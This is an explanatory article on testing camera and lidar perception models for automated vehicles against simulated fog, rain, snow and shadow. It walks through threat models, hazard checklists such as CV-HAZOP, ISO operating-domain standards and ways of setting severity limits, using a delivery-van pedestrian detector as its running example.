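# Testing machine learning models against simulated fog, snow, rain and shadow

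## What it means to test a model against its environment

Cars, drones, aircraft and surveillance systems increasingly rely on machine learning models to identify what is nearby from sensor readings. The sensors are mostly cameras, lidar (which times reflected laser pulses) and radar. Fog, snow, rain, low sun and deep shadow all change what these sensors record. A model that finds pedestrians reliably on a bright afternoon may miss one on a foggy morning, even though no part has broken and nobody has tampered with the system. Testing a model against its environment means deliberately looking for such failures. Testers list the conditions a system may meet, simulate them at chosen strengths, search for the ones that cause errors, and check how far the results hold outdoors.

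In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In one of them, NHTSA reported, the car killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 there had been nine such crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either did not detect that its cameras had degraded or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA has since upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis.

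### A pedestrian detector on a delivery van

Suppose a company wants to run a delivery van in a town at up to 40 km/h, with one forward camera and a model that detects pedestrians in each frame. If the van takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs about 18 metres to stop. The company's testers first list conditions that might make the detector miss a pedestrian: fog, low sun, drops on the windscreen, the hard shadow under a railway bridge. They then set limits for these conditions, such as fog with visibility down to 50 metres. Visibility here is the distance at which contrast falls to 5 per cent of its original value. They simulate the conditions by altering clear recordings or rendering whole scenes. They can't test every combination, so they use early results to pick the ones most likely to cause a miss. They score the detector's results, then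 drive the van in real fog and compare.

In *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, Pettersen and Zhu (2026) tested four published detectors on ordinary images with simulated fog, rain, snow, shadow and other lighting effects. They increased the effects in small steps until the detector's output first went wrong.

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) uses "perception" for the sensors and software that together produce a world model, typically a list of objects, which the planning software uses to decide how to drive. A detector supplies entries for that list, each with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a box marking the object's place in the image. If a person is there but the list has no entry for them, the detector has made a missed detection, or false negative.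 If the list has an entry for a person who isn't there, the entry is a false detection, or false positive, which engineers also call a ghost object. Missed detections are the more obvious danger, but false ones matter too, because a van that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind.

Most detectors attach a confidence score to each box, and an engineer picks the cut-off below which the software discards it. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed objects but increases false detections. Fog tends to lower the scores of boxes around real people, so a cut-off that worked well on clear images can start discarding those boxes.

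To count either error, the testers also need to know who was really in the road, which Hoss and colleagues call the reference. Simulation is attractive partly because the testers put the pedestrian there themselves, so they already know.

### Why training on clear images is not enough

A pedestrian detector learns from training data, which consists of images in which people have marked the pedestrians. Training adjusts the model's parameters until its output matches the marks. Engineers then measure the detector on test data, images they held back from training. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) sets out the usual assumption that every image in both sets is drawn independently from the same distribution. If it holds, a good test score is a fair forecast of performance in use.

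If a company recorded all its images on clear days, the held-back test images are clear as well, and a pedestrian detector's score of 99 per cent on them does not measure how well it works in fog. In uniform fog, contrast decays exponentially with distance, so at 50 metres' visibility a pedestrian 18 metres away keeps about a third of their original contrast. Outlines fade and the texture of clothing disappears. If the detector came to depend on those cues, its training did not correct it, because depending on them caused no errors on clear images.

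*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes tests on CURE-TSR, a collection of road sign images with graded amounts of snow. Every classifier did well at snow level 2, but by level 5 the ordinary ones had lost nearly 40 per cent of their accuracy. Others, trained on difficult examples sought out in the same data, lost between 20 and 25 per cent. The training method therefore matters as well as the supply of snowy images, though even the better method left a large drop.

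### From the attacker to the weather

A standard tool in computer security is the threat model, a written account of what could make a system fail, within what limits, and which failures matter. In security the cause is a person, the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal might be to have a malicious program pass as harmless. Knowledge ranges from complete access to the model's parameters (white-box) to none (black-box). Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make to the input.

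Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers need a threat model even when security is not their motive, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, if a company claims that its detector works in bad weather, it can excuse any failure by saying the weather was too bad, and a critic can refute the claim with fog so thick that no camera could record a person.

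The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning explicitly excludes failures that arise without an adversary (NIST, 2025), so it does not help here. But the three-part form still applies with some substitutions.

| Part | With an attacker | With the environment, for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The error the attacker wants | The failures that matter: a person in the van's path still unreported at 18 metres, hard braking for a ghost, no warning that the camera has degraded |
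| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the model | What the tester may use to choose conditions: the parameters, the confidence scores or only the final boxes |
| Permitted actions | Changes the attacker can make to the input | Conditions the van can meet, with limits on their severity and on which may occur together |

The knowledge row describes the tester's access to the model, because weather has no knowledge of it. That access affects how many failures the tester finds, and therefore how much confidence to place in a test that finds none.

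The substitution is easiest to see in the mathematics. Carlini and colleagues give a common definition of robustness as the expected worst-case loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L(f(x'),y)\right].$$

Here *x* is an image and *y* the correct answer, *f* is the model, *L* measures how bad its error is, and *D* is a distance between images. The attacker may pick any altered image *x′* within distance *ε* of the original. For weather, the tester replaces that small neighbourhood with a set *C* of permitted conditions and a simulator *φ* that adds condition *c* to the image:

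$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{c\in C} L(f(\varphi(x,c)),y)\right].$$

Two testers who choose different sets *C* will get different numbers for the same detector, and neither number means much without its set. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models that act through machines, likewise warns against comparing attackers' success rates across threat models.

### Which changes to permit

The best-known argument for basing the permitted changes on real situations comes from security research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed a large literature on defending image classifiers. In nearly all of it, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only by less than some small distance *ε*. But pirates who stream a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture, and spammers build their images from scratch.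 Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable.

Papers often justified limiting attackers to small changes with the example of someone who subtly alters a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. That takes skill and may not work, while knocking the sign over requires no skill and always works. Wind also blows signs over, so a car's designers must handle missing signs even if there is no attacker. On this view, a classifier that resists tiny pixel changes but does worse on ordinary signs is not obviously an improvement.

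Distance between pixel values is also a poor guide to which changes are harmless. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that it counts as a large change on the usual measures. Fog alters almost every pixel, often by a lot, yet a human driver can still plainly see the pedestrian. A test that permits only small pixel changes therefore leaves out most of the fog the van will meet and includes finely tuned speckle that no weather produces. Pettersen and Zhu set aside the standard attack-based measures because attack examples typically do not represent bad weather or light.

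The argument also counts against careless weather tests. A simulator can render a blizzard under bright noon sun, but a model that fails on that image has failed under a threat model that nobody has justified.

### "Adversarial" without an adversary

People who test against weather often call their work adversarial, a word with two meanings that are easily confused. It can mean that an intelligent opponent wants the system to fail, or only that the tester acts as an attacker would in order to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues accept both as reasons for the research, and they defend the second with arithmetic. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a tester who runs a million has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, and will almost certainly be unable to tell the system from a perfect one. A tester who searches for the failure may find it.

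The objection is that weather has no intent. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the term "adversarial example" requires a clear idea of an adversary. They add that any procedure for producing inputs that does not depend on the defender's model just defines a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Fog fits this description because it does not thicken where the van's detector is weakest or change in response to a software update. Treating it as an adversary overstates the danger, since the van may meet the worst case in *C* only once in a century.

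This objection is right about risk and does little damage to the search. A worst-case search answers the question "is there a permitted condition in which the detector fails?" How often the van will meet that condition is a separate question, and for that the testers need an average over the local weather:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{c\sim P}\left[L(f(\varphi(x,c)),y)\right],$$

with *P* the probability of each condition. The frequencies can decide which model to use. Suppose extra training on fog costs the detector 1 percentage point of accuracy on clear days and gains it 12 points in fog. By accuracy alone, the trade pays only if fog fills more than one hour in thirteen, about 7.7 per cent of driving time. Gilmer and colleagues show the same sum for a classifier hardened against attack, where the break-even point was an attacker present 7.1 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how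 often attackers will turn up, whereas the town's weather station has records of fog. (Accuracy alone is too crude for a safety decision, of course, if the misses in fog are the ones that kill people.)

Carlini and colleagues write that if a powerful adversary cannot make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that it will not misbehave by chance. But they also say that finding the true worst case is usually intractable, so testers approximate it. If the search for failures was limited, or *C* left out wet snow on the lens, finding no failures is weak evidence that none will occur.

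*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that errors caused by an attacker and errors on randomly corrupted images are two forms of the same phenomenon. Research on attacks and research on corruptions therefore have reason to borrow each other's methods, but this doesn't justify skipping the fog test, since fog and random noise change an image in quite different ways.

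### Operating conditions and hazards without faults

For a road vehicle, the natural source of *C* is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions its makers designed the system to operate in. These can concern place, time, the vehicle or the environment, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets out a taxonomy and format for describing them. The van's ODD might be streets in this town, speeds up to 40 km/h, daylight, no snowfall and visibility above 100 metres.

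Fog at 50 metres' visibility lies outside the ODD, but it is still worth testing, partly because fog can thicken in the middle of a delivery round. ISO (2022) lists leaving the ODD, along with a sensor blocked by ice, as an event that needs a response from the driver or the system. It also counts switching the system on outside its ODD as foreseeable misuse, which the makers have to consider. The van therefore needs to detect pedestrians inside the ODD and recognise when it has left it. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns something close to the second requirement.

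The standard behind these definitions is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). Older safety engineering for cars, under the ISO 26262 series, deals with faults such as a failed chip or a software bug. A detector that misses a person in fog may have no such fault. It may work as designed, but the design doesn't handle fog well enough. "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards of this sort. It excludes attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities, which ISO refers to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

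ISO describes such a hazard as the result of a chain of events. In the van's case, fog is the triggering condition, a specific condition of the scenario that starts the chain. It activates an existing functional insufficiency, here a detector whose range shrinks as contrast falls. The detector's output is then deficient (the pedestrian is missing from the list), and the van behaves hazardously by failing to brake. Harm follows if somebody is in the way and no one regains control in time. The insufficiency may also lie in the specification, for instance if nobody wrote down that the van must slow when visibility drops. ISO calls fog only a *potential* triggering condition until testers have shown that it can start this chain, and much of the testing is finding out which potential conditions can actually start it.

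Test results can also change the ODD. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) treats failures under combined simulated conditions as evidence about where the ODD should end. One severe case combined full cloud, maximum precipitation, 57.14 per cent fog density and a sun 10 degrees above the horizon, with a tree blocking part of the view. Taking the test conditions from the ODD and the ODD from the tests is mildly circular. This is harmless if the company narrows the van's permitted conditions when the detector fails and keeps the van parked when those conditions do not hold. But someone must be able to check the limits on the day, and weather forecasts do not give fog density as a percentage of a simulator's maximum. Regulators have not filled the gap. Pettersen and Zhu report that few of the testing requirements governments have proposed set numerical performance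 benchmarks for different environmental conditions.

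## Listing the conditions that could make a model fail

The van's testers started with fog, low sun, drops on the windscreen and the shadow under a railway bridge, all of which anyone who has driven in bad weather could have named. They also need to find the conditions they missed, because they will only simulate what is on their list.

Listing every possible image is hopeless. A greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels, each with 256 possible levels of brightness, can take

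$$256^{640\times 480}\approx 10^{739{,}811}$$

different forms. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP* (2015), conclude that testers have to sort images into classes and test a representative of each. But the classes are hard to define, because nobody can write down mathematically what all pictures of a tree have in common. So they listed the things that make a scene hard to interpret, using a method that safety engineers had developed for industrial plants.

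### The five steps of CV-HAZOP

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers divide a system into parts and consider how each part might deviate from what its designers intended. In a chemical plant, the part might be a pipe and the deviation "less flow". Fault tree analysis, another standard method, starts with a known accident and works back to its causes, so it helps little with accidents nobody has thought of. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP because it works when engineers know little about the system in advance, and because its fixed vocabulary of deviations prompts ideas.

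The team first modelled the system, treating vision as a flow of information carried to the camera by light. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off one or more objects and enters the observer (the camera), which turns it into data for an algorithm. Information can be lost at any point along the way. The team defined a hazard as a circumstance that causes such a loss, and assigned it to the place where the loss first occurs. If fog hides a pedestrian from the van's detector, the hazard is assigned to the air, even though the error shows up only in the detector's output.

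Next the team divided the model into seven locations: light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the observer's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They gave each location its own parameters, 52 in all. The medium's five parameters are transparency, spectrum (its colour), texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles.

The fourth step was to choose 17 guide words, short expressions that each suggest a kind of deviation. Seven are standard in any HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". The team added five for space, such as "where else" and "close/remote", and five for time, such as "faster/slower".

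Finally they applied every guide word to every parameter, which gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. For each one, contributors wrote down what it could mean, what would follow and how that could damage the result. For example, "light source, intensity, more" means that a lamp shines more strongly than expected. The consequence is too much light in the scene, and the hazard is that the objects lit by the lamp are overexposed. At least three contributors worked on each location, and the contributors then compared and discussed their results. The exercise took a year and produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. Some combinations have no meaning, such as "close" or "remote" applied to a camera's electronics.

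### Deriving fog, shadow and a drop of water

The van's conditions are all in the published *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, though seldom under their everyday names.

| The van's condition | Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Medium, transparency | Less | The air is optically thicker than expected | Low contrast leads to mismatches; underexposure |
| Fog | Medium, transparency | Remote | Transparency falls with distance | Distant objects are too faint to detect |
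| Fog | Medium, particles | More | More particles than expected scatter the light | Object recognition gets worse, perhaps severely |
| Shadow | Light sources, number | Less | There are fewer sources than expected, so more and sharper shadows | Shadows confuse the algorithm |
| Shadow | Light sources, position | No | The position of the source is unknown | The algorithm mistakes a shadow for an object |
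| Drop | Observer's optics, transparency | Part of | Part of the optics is less transparent than expected | Defocused areas cause detection errors |
| Drop | Observer's optics, lens geometry | Part of | Part of the lens has a different shape than expected | Distances and object sizes come out wrong |

The testers had already listed fog, but the guide words help by turning up variations they had not considered. "Where else", applied to particles, gives fog that is denser in one part of the scene than in another. "Temporal aperiodic", applied to transparency, gives fog that thickens and thins irregularly, so an algorithm calibrated for one density works well at one moment and badly the next. "Close", applied to particles, gives a single snowflake near the lens that covers much of the picture and is mistaken for a real object. For the van, the first is a fog bank that begins halfway down the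 street, and the last is a snowflake that makes it brake unnecessarily. A simulator that only adds uniform haze would not produce either of these conditions.

The conditions in the shadow rows can also cause two opposite errors. The detector may miss a person standing under the bridge, or it may report the edge of the shadow as an obstacle.

A water drop on the lens is harder to look up in the checklist, whose example for a partly obscured lens is dirt. Dirt mainly blocks light, but a drop is transparent and curved, so it also bends light as a small extra lens would. The reader has to notice this and also look under lens geometry, where the row concerns the lens itself and does not mention water. A row on optics that let no light through is closer to NHTSA's concern about Tesla's cameras, because the hazard is that the sensor doesn't detect its own blindness and reports exaggerated or extrapolated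 data.

The checklist is also uneven. Some combinations contain only the word "MISSING", and many rows only refer to other rows. In one annotated copy, a later user has set up colours to mark rows as not safety-related or not applicable to the user's own approach. Zendel and colleagues expect testers to do this sort of filtering, first writing down what their system is for and where it must work, and then striking out the entries that don't apply.

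### What three datasets left out

Zendel and colleagues applied the list to stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between the images of two cameras. The algorithms were supposed to work in rooms and on roads, including in snow, fog and rain. Six experts reviewed the 947 entries and judged 552 not applicable and 289 relevant. They could not decide on the other 106 from the existing test data alone.

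The experts then searched three widely used test datasets for at least one example of each relevant hazard. They found examples of 34 hazards (12 per cent) in Middlebury 2006 and 57 (20 per cent) in Middlebury 2014, which both show indoor scenes, and 76 (26 per cent) in KITTI, which shows street scenes. Most of these hazards involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture, or one object hiding another. Many of the effects that arise in the medium were absent from all three datasets, so an algorithm could have led the rankings on all of them without being properly tested in fog.

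These percentages depend heavily on the experts' filtering. If all 106 undecided entries turned out to be relevant and absent from KITTI, its coverage would drop from 26 to 19 per cent with the same images. One example is also enough to count a hazard as covered, and Zendel and colleagues suggest leaving out test data whose hazards the set already contains. This keeps a dataset small, but it is risky for a learned detector, which may work on one foggy picture and fail on the next. A tick beside "medium less transparent" does not record how thick the fog was.

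In the second half of the trial, the team checked whether the hazards were difficult. The experts outlined the affected area in each image. The team then ran six stereo algorithms on the datasets and counted a pixel as wrong if its match was more than two pixels off. In all 18 pairings of algorithm and dataset, the share of wrong pixels was 1.05 to 2.23 times as high inside the outlines as over the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error as the whole image, so the small size of the outlined areas does not explain the difference.

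The KITTI results were the most erratic. The dataset's reference distances came from a laser scanner, which is also affected by reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials. Only 37 per cent of the pixels inside the outlines had a reference distance, against 46 per cent overall, so the areas that most needed checking had less data to check against.

The trial is good evidence that experts with this list can point to the difficult parts of a picture, but it doesn't show whether the list is complete. To test that, someone would have to collect failures without using the list and then check how many of them are on it.

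### Extending the list to lidar

Adding a lidar to a camera helps much less in fog if the fog blinds both sensors. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (Zendel, Huemer and colleagues, 2023) extends CV-HAZOP to find out which hazards the two sensors share.

They changed the model in two places and kept the rest of its structure. A lidar supplies its own light, so they split the old "light sources" location into outside sources, such as the sun, and an emitter, the laser. They also added two parameters for registration, the process that joins separate distance measurements into one picture. Local registration covers a single sweep of the laser, and global registration combines several sweeps. Five experts produced 136 lidar entries, each linked to an existing entry for stereo vision, though the linked faults can differ. For example, a very dark object looks textureless to a pair of cameras,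 while a lidar may get no signal back from it.

The team then looked for shared failures in A2D2, a driving dataset published by Audi. Image classifiers flagged 3,455 of about 41,000 frames in which particles, overexposure or underexposure had degraded the camera image. People then checked the lidar data for each flagged frame by hand. Particles, often in spray from cars on wet motorways, were actually present in 623 frames. The lidar data was degraded in 426 of these (68 per cent), and badly in 181. Overexposure was present in 2,690 frames, but the lidar data was degraded in only 228 of them (8 per cent), and badly in four.

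On these figures, a lidar looks like a much better backup against glare than against spray. The glare result is weaker than it looks, though, because much of the overexposure was bright sky without the sun in view, where a lidar has nothing to measure anyway. The spray result matters for any calculation that treats sensor failures as independent. If each sensor misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in spray and the misses are independent, both sensors will miss the same person 1 per cent of the time. If the same spray causes both misses, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent. Because the search began with degraded camera images, it could not find conditions that degrade only the lidar data.

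### Starting from the physics of the sensor

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (version 4.0, 2026) begins with how sensors work. The association argues that engineers have to break rain down into physical effects, such as a weaker sensor signal or less grip between tyre and road. It is also sceptical of lists compiled from traffic recordings, because public driving data consist mostly of images and trajectories and often don't show why a perception error occurred.

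The framework divides driving into perception, decision and operation, each with its own disturbances. A perception disturbance is anything that stops the sensors from correctly detecting or recognising the surroundings. The association sorts the causes into ten groups by where they lie: on the vehicle or sensor, in the surroundings, or in the thing the sensor is meant to recognise. It then lists the mechanisms by which each type of sensor can go wrong. For radar and lidar, these concern the signal from the target, noise, and unwanted signals from other things. For cameras, they cover each stage from the lens through the electronics to the recognition software. Finally, the association draws up a matrix for each sensor, with causes as rows and mechanisms as columns, and marks effects as small, medium or large.

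The matrices show differences between sensors that a general list of weather would leave out. Fog can have a large effect on lidar and cameras, but even dense fog has only a small effect on radar. An even film of water over the front of the radar has a large effect, so if the van's makers add a radar to cope with fog, they need to test it with water on its front.

The camera matrix is also more specific than CV-HAZOP about water on the windscreen. It has separate rows for water that hides part of the image, water that adds noise to it and drops that refract light, and it marks the largest effect for refraction. It lists the shadow of a guardrail among the road-surface disturbances, next to worn lane markings and wheel tracks, because a camera used to detect lane lines may misidentify the shadow as a lane line.

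If several causes share a column, the association treats them as interchangeable. Testers can pick one, provided that its range is at least as severe as anything in the ODD, which greatly shortens the list of tests. The framework also gives numerical limits for some disturbances. Annex E works out models and test scenarios for eleven mechanisms, including loss of contrast from things in the air for cameras and reflections from raindrops for lidar.

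However, two causes can have the same effect on a sensor but different effects on a trained model. Fog and blown sand both hide a pedestrian by lowering contrast, but a detector may have been trained on many images of fog and none of blown sand. *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency* (Xing, Jia and colleagues, 2022) has the same limitation. It also derives conditions from how sensors work, tracing a chain from dense fog to a poor signal, degraded data, missing features and a recognition error. The paper describes a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm as impractical, and for that part of the chain it uses general features of the target, such as colour, texture and shape.

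Their method still found real failures. It produced 87 triggering conditions for a self-driving road sweeper, and eight of the 20 that the team tested in the field set off risky behaviour. That is a high yield for a list written largely at a desk, but it is weak evidence about the 67 untested conditions.

The physical approach still relies on expert judgement, but at a different step. Someone had to decide that fog has a small effect on radar and a large one on lidar, and the lidar matrix has only question marks for a frozen road. The association has compared its traffic scenarios with accident records from Germany, the United States and Japan to look for omissions. The framework has no corresponding annex for perception disturbances, probably because accident records seldom include what the sensor received.

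### Starting from a standard list of operating conditions

ISO 34503, a taxonomy for describing an ODD, gives companies, regulators and insurers a common set of headings. Its table of contents lists the environmental conditions as weather (air temperature, wind, rainfall and snowfall), particulates, illumination and connectivity. Roads and traffic have separate headings.

People often call such a list an ODD taxonomy. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that it really classifies the whole operational domain, meaning everything a vehicle might meet. One system's ODD is a subset of this domain, which its makers mark out with statements of the form

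$$A \bowtie d,$$

where *A* is an attribute from the taxonomy, *d* is a value and ⋈ stands for one of =, <, >, ≤ or ≥. The van's ODD then includes the statements "visibility > 100 m", "snowfall = none" and "speed ≤ 40 km/h". Each one is true or false at a particular time and place, so the van can be inside its ODD at the depot and outside it by the river ten minutes later.

Working through the headings in order helps the testers remember temperature, wind and connectivity, which are easy to overlook when thinking only about light. But a list of conditions does not explain how they cause failures. Nothing in the heading "Rainfall" prompts the van's testers to look for drops on the windscreen. The drops are a state of the vehicle, for which the environmental clauses have no heading, although an annex extends the scheme to conditions inside the vehicle. The testers will consider the shadow under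 the bridge only if they combine illumination with a structure from another part of the list.

The standard also does not cover test procedures or the monitoring of conditions on the road. A committee chose the headings by judgement, and each company chooses the values. A limit such as "visibility > 100 m" is only as reliable as the evidence that the detector works at 101 metres.

### Starting from failures in the field

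The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is a software library that alters images to imitate the problems cameras have in use. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists 20 such problems. For each problem, it gives the likely impact, a root cause and the settings affected, such as ground cameras, ships, drones or satellites. Most entries include a sample picture, and many of the pictures come from surveillance footage.

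Some of the conditions on the list don't come from the physics of light. The data accompanying a video may be wrong or out of sync with it. Text burned into the picture can cover the target, an overloaded camera can drop or duplicate frames, and an overheated one can stop sending video. People who have run cameras for years know about these problems, but a tester who starts from the weather probably won't think of them, even though a hot afternoon could cause both camera faults at once.

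NRTK lists mist, fog and snow as problems for cameras on the ground and at sea, and clouds as a problem for drones and satellites, so a team that reused the van's list for a drone would need to revise it.

A separate risk matrix links problems to the functions that simulate them. It includes a haze function for fog and another function for drops on the lens, but it omits shadow. The longer list includes shadow, with a warning that features in shadow may be undetectable, but gives no function for simulating it. Only eight of the 20 problems in that list have a function. NRTK also gives access to an outside image library, which can fill some of the gaps. A team that mistook the matrix for the full list would test the van in haze and with wet lenses, but not in the shadow under the bridge.

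Each problem in the matrix also has a severity rating of "low" or "high", with no scale or reason given. Extreme illumination is rated "low", but the van's testers might well disagree if the winter afternoon sun were shining into the camera.

### Four places for the same shadow

| | CV-HAZOP | Japanese framework, for cameras | ISO 34503 | NRTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Medium | Space between sensor and target, or background | Particulates | Optical path |
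| Shadow | Light sources | Road surface; strong light with shade | Illumination combined with a structure | Target |
| Drop | Observer's optics | Front surface of the sensor | No environmental heading | Sensor |

The lists mostly agree about fog, and three of them agree about the drop. They classify the shadow differently, and each classification suggests a different test. If a list puts the shadow under the light source, testers vary the height of the sun and the sharpness of the shadow's edge. If it puts the shadow under the road surface, they check whether the model detects lines and obstacles that aren't there. If it puts the shadow under the target, they place a pedestrian inside it. The van needs all of these tests, but a team working from a single list could easily run only one.

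All of these lists depend on expert judgement, but some are easier for an outsider to check than others. A HAZOP records every combination the analysts considered, including those they couldn't make sense of, so a critic can point to a row and disagree. The Japanese matrices can be checked the same way, cell by cell. A list based on experience contains what somebody happened to notice, and it doesn't show whether whoever wrote it considered and rejected a missing condition or never encountered it. Even a HAZOP that uses a full set of guide words can miss a condition that nobody imagined.

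For a van with one camera, a sensible order is to take the headings from ISO 34503, apply the guide words to each, and use the Japanese camera matrix to separate the physical effects. The testers can then add any conditions from NRTK's list and the company's own breakdown reports that the first three steps missed. The resulting list will be long, and most of its entries will still have no numbers. For example, "Medium, transparency, less" covers everything from a faint haze to fog in which the driver can't see the bonnet.

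## Setting severity limits and choosing combinations

The van's testers have to put numbers on "medium, transparency, less" before they can simulate it. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association does this in three stages. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as fog. A logical scenario adds a range for each quantity, such as visibility from 50 to 1,000 metres. A concrete scenario fixes the values for one test, such as visibility of 80 metres. Choosing the range takes the most judgement, because a pass gives little evidence about conditions outside it.

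### Fog, rain and shadow as quantities

Visibility is a convenient measure of fog because weather stations already report it, but it has more than one definition. The van's limits use a contrast threshold of 5 per cent. The association notes that 2 per cent is also used, which gives the same fog a visibility of 65 metres instead of 50. A single visibility figure describes only uniform fog. For patchy fog, the association distinguishes fog around the target from fog along the lane, and treats the speed of change and the duration as separate quantities.

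Rain is measured by the depth of water that falls in an hour. Two showers of 20 millimetres per hour can consist of different drops, so for lidar the association also specifies the drops' size, fall speed and direction. Ten minutes of rain at 60 millimetres per hour followed by fifty dry minutes averages 10 millimetres per hour, so an hourly record understates the rain in which the van's camera had to operate. The rate is also a poor measure of water on the windscreen, which depends on the wipers and the van's speed and needs its own scale.

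Describing a shadow's severity takes at least three quantities, including the angle of the sun and the darkness of the shadow. Testers can calculate the sun's angle from latitude, date and time. At 50 degrees north, the midday sun stands about 63 degrees high in late June and 17 degrees in late December, so the shadow of a 1.75-metre pedestrian grows from less than a metre to almost six. Testers can express darkness as the light on the sunlit road divided by the light in the shadow, both in lux.

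The remaining quantity is the shadow's position, relative to the pedestrian and within the picture. The same shadow is a different test at 40 metres than at 10 metres, because cameras typically set their exposure from the average brightness of part of the previous frame, as the association describes in its model of overexposure. While sunlit road fills most of the frame, a person under the railway bridge comes out nearly black. As the van gets closer, the shadow fills more of the frame, the camera compensates, and the street beyond the bridge may turn white.

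### Physical units and levels from 1 to 5

Many image tests use arbitrary levels instead, often from 1 to 5, like the graded snow on the road signs described earlier. Levels are enough for comparing two detectors on the same pictures, and sometimes they are the only option, since dirt on a windscreen, for example, has no agreed unit. But weather stations don't report these levels, and level 3 fog is not necessarily as hard for a detector as level 3 snow.

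Levels can also hide the effect of distance. Suppose level 3 haze leaves every object in the picture with a third of its contrast. That corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres for a pedestrian 18 metres away, but about 165 metres for one 60 metres away. No single visibility fits the whole picture, so the testers can't compare it with the van's limit of 100 metres.

Evenly spaced severity steps can be a poor choice, even in physical units. Reducing visibility from 400 to 300 metres lowers the contrast of a pedestrian 18 metres away only from 87 to 84 per cent, while reducing it from 100 to 50 metres lowers the contrast from 58 to 34 per cent. Halving the visibility at each step puts more of the tests at low visibilities, where the image changes most.

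### Limits from law and from weather records

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association bases the limits of its ranges on laws and regulations, and on statistics. Its example of a legal limit is that roads close when visibility drops below 50 metres, and an automated car should not be driving on a closed road. The statistics cover quantities such as rainfall, brightness and the height of the sun.

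A legal limit is easy to defend and check, but the people who wrote it did not have detectors in mind. It may not apply to an ordinary town street, and fog can thicken faster than anyone can close a road. Many conditions, such as low sun, have no legal limit.

Testers who use weather statistics to set limits have to decide which conditions are too rare to test. They can't judge the rarity of a combination from the rarity of each condition alone, because weather conditions are not independent. Suppose the van's testers take the worst 1 per cent of hours for each of five conditions. If the conditions were independent, all five extremes would coincide in one hour in ten billion, or about once in a million years, and testing that combination would be a waste of effort. But heavy rain brings dark skies and wet windscreens, so a combination that seems extremely rare under that assumption may occur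 every autumn. Testers need records of conditions occurring together, which are harder to find than separate records of each.

### The competent and careful driver

The association starts from a United Nations principle that automated vehicles must not cause injury accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The legal and statistical limits define which conditions are foreseeable. To judge which accidents are preventable, the association uses a competent and careful human driver, who is skilled, obeys the law and stays alert throughout. Within the foreseeable range of fog, the van's automated system must avoid collisions at least as well as this driver.

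The association deliberately sets a higher standard than average driving. It bases its reference on attentive drivers in experiments because real drivers get distracted and hesitate, although courts commonly judge negligence against an ordinary driver.

The rule applies to the whole system, including all the sensors together and everything that uses their output. A sensor may therefore do worse than a human eye if the rest of the system makes up for it. Suppose a careful driver takes 1.2 seconds to react and the van takes 0.5 seconds. At 40 km/h, with the same brakes, the driver needs about 26 metres to stop and the van needs about 18. A driver who first sees a pedestrian at 25 metres can't stop in time, but the van can, even if its detector finds the same person only at 20 metres.

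The comparison depends heavily on speed, though. A careful driver slows down in fog, and at 25 km/h needs only about 13 metres to stop. If the calculation assumes a driver who stays at 40 km/h, a better result for the van shows only that it outperforms a careless driver.

### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

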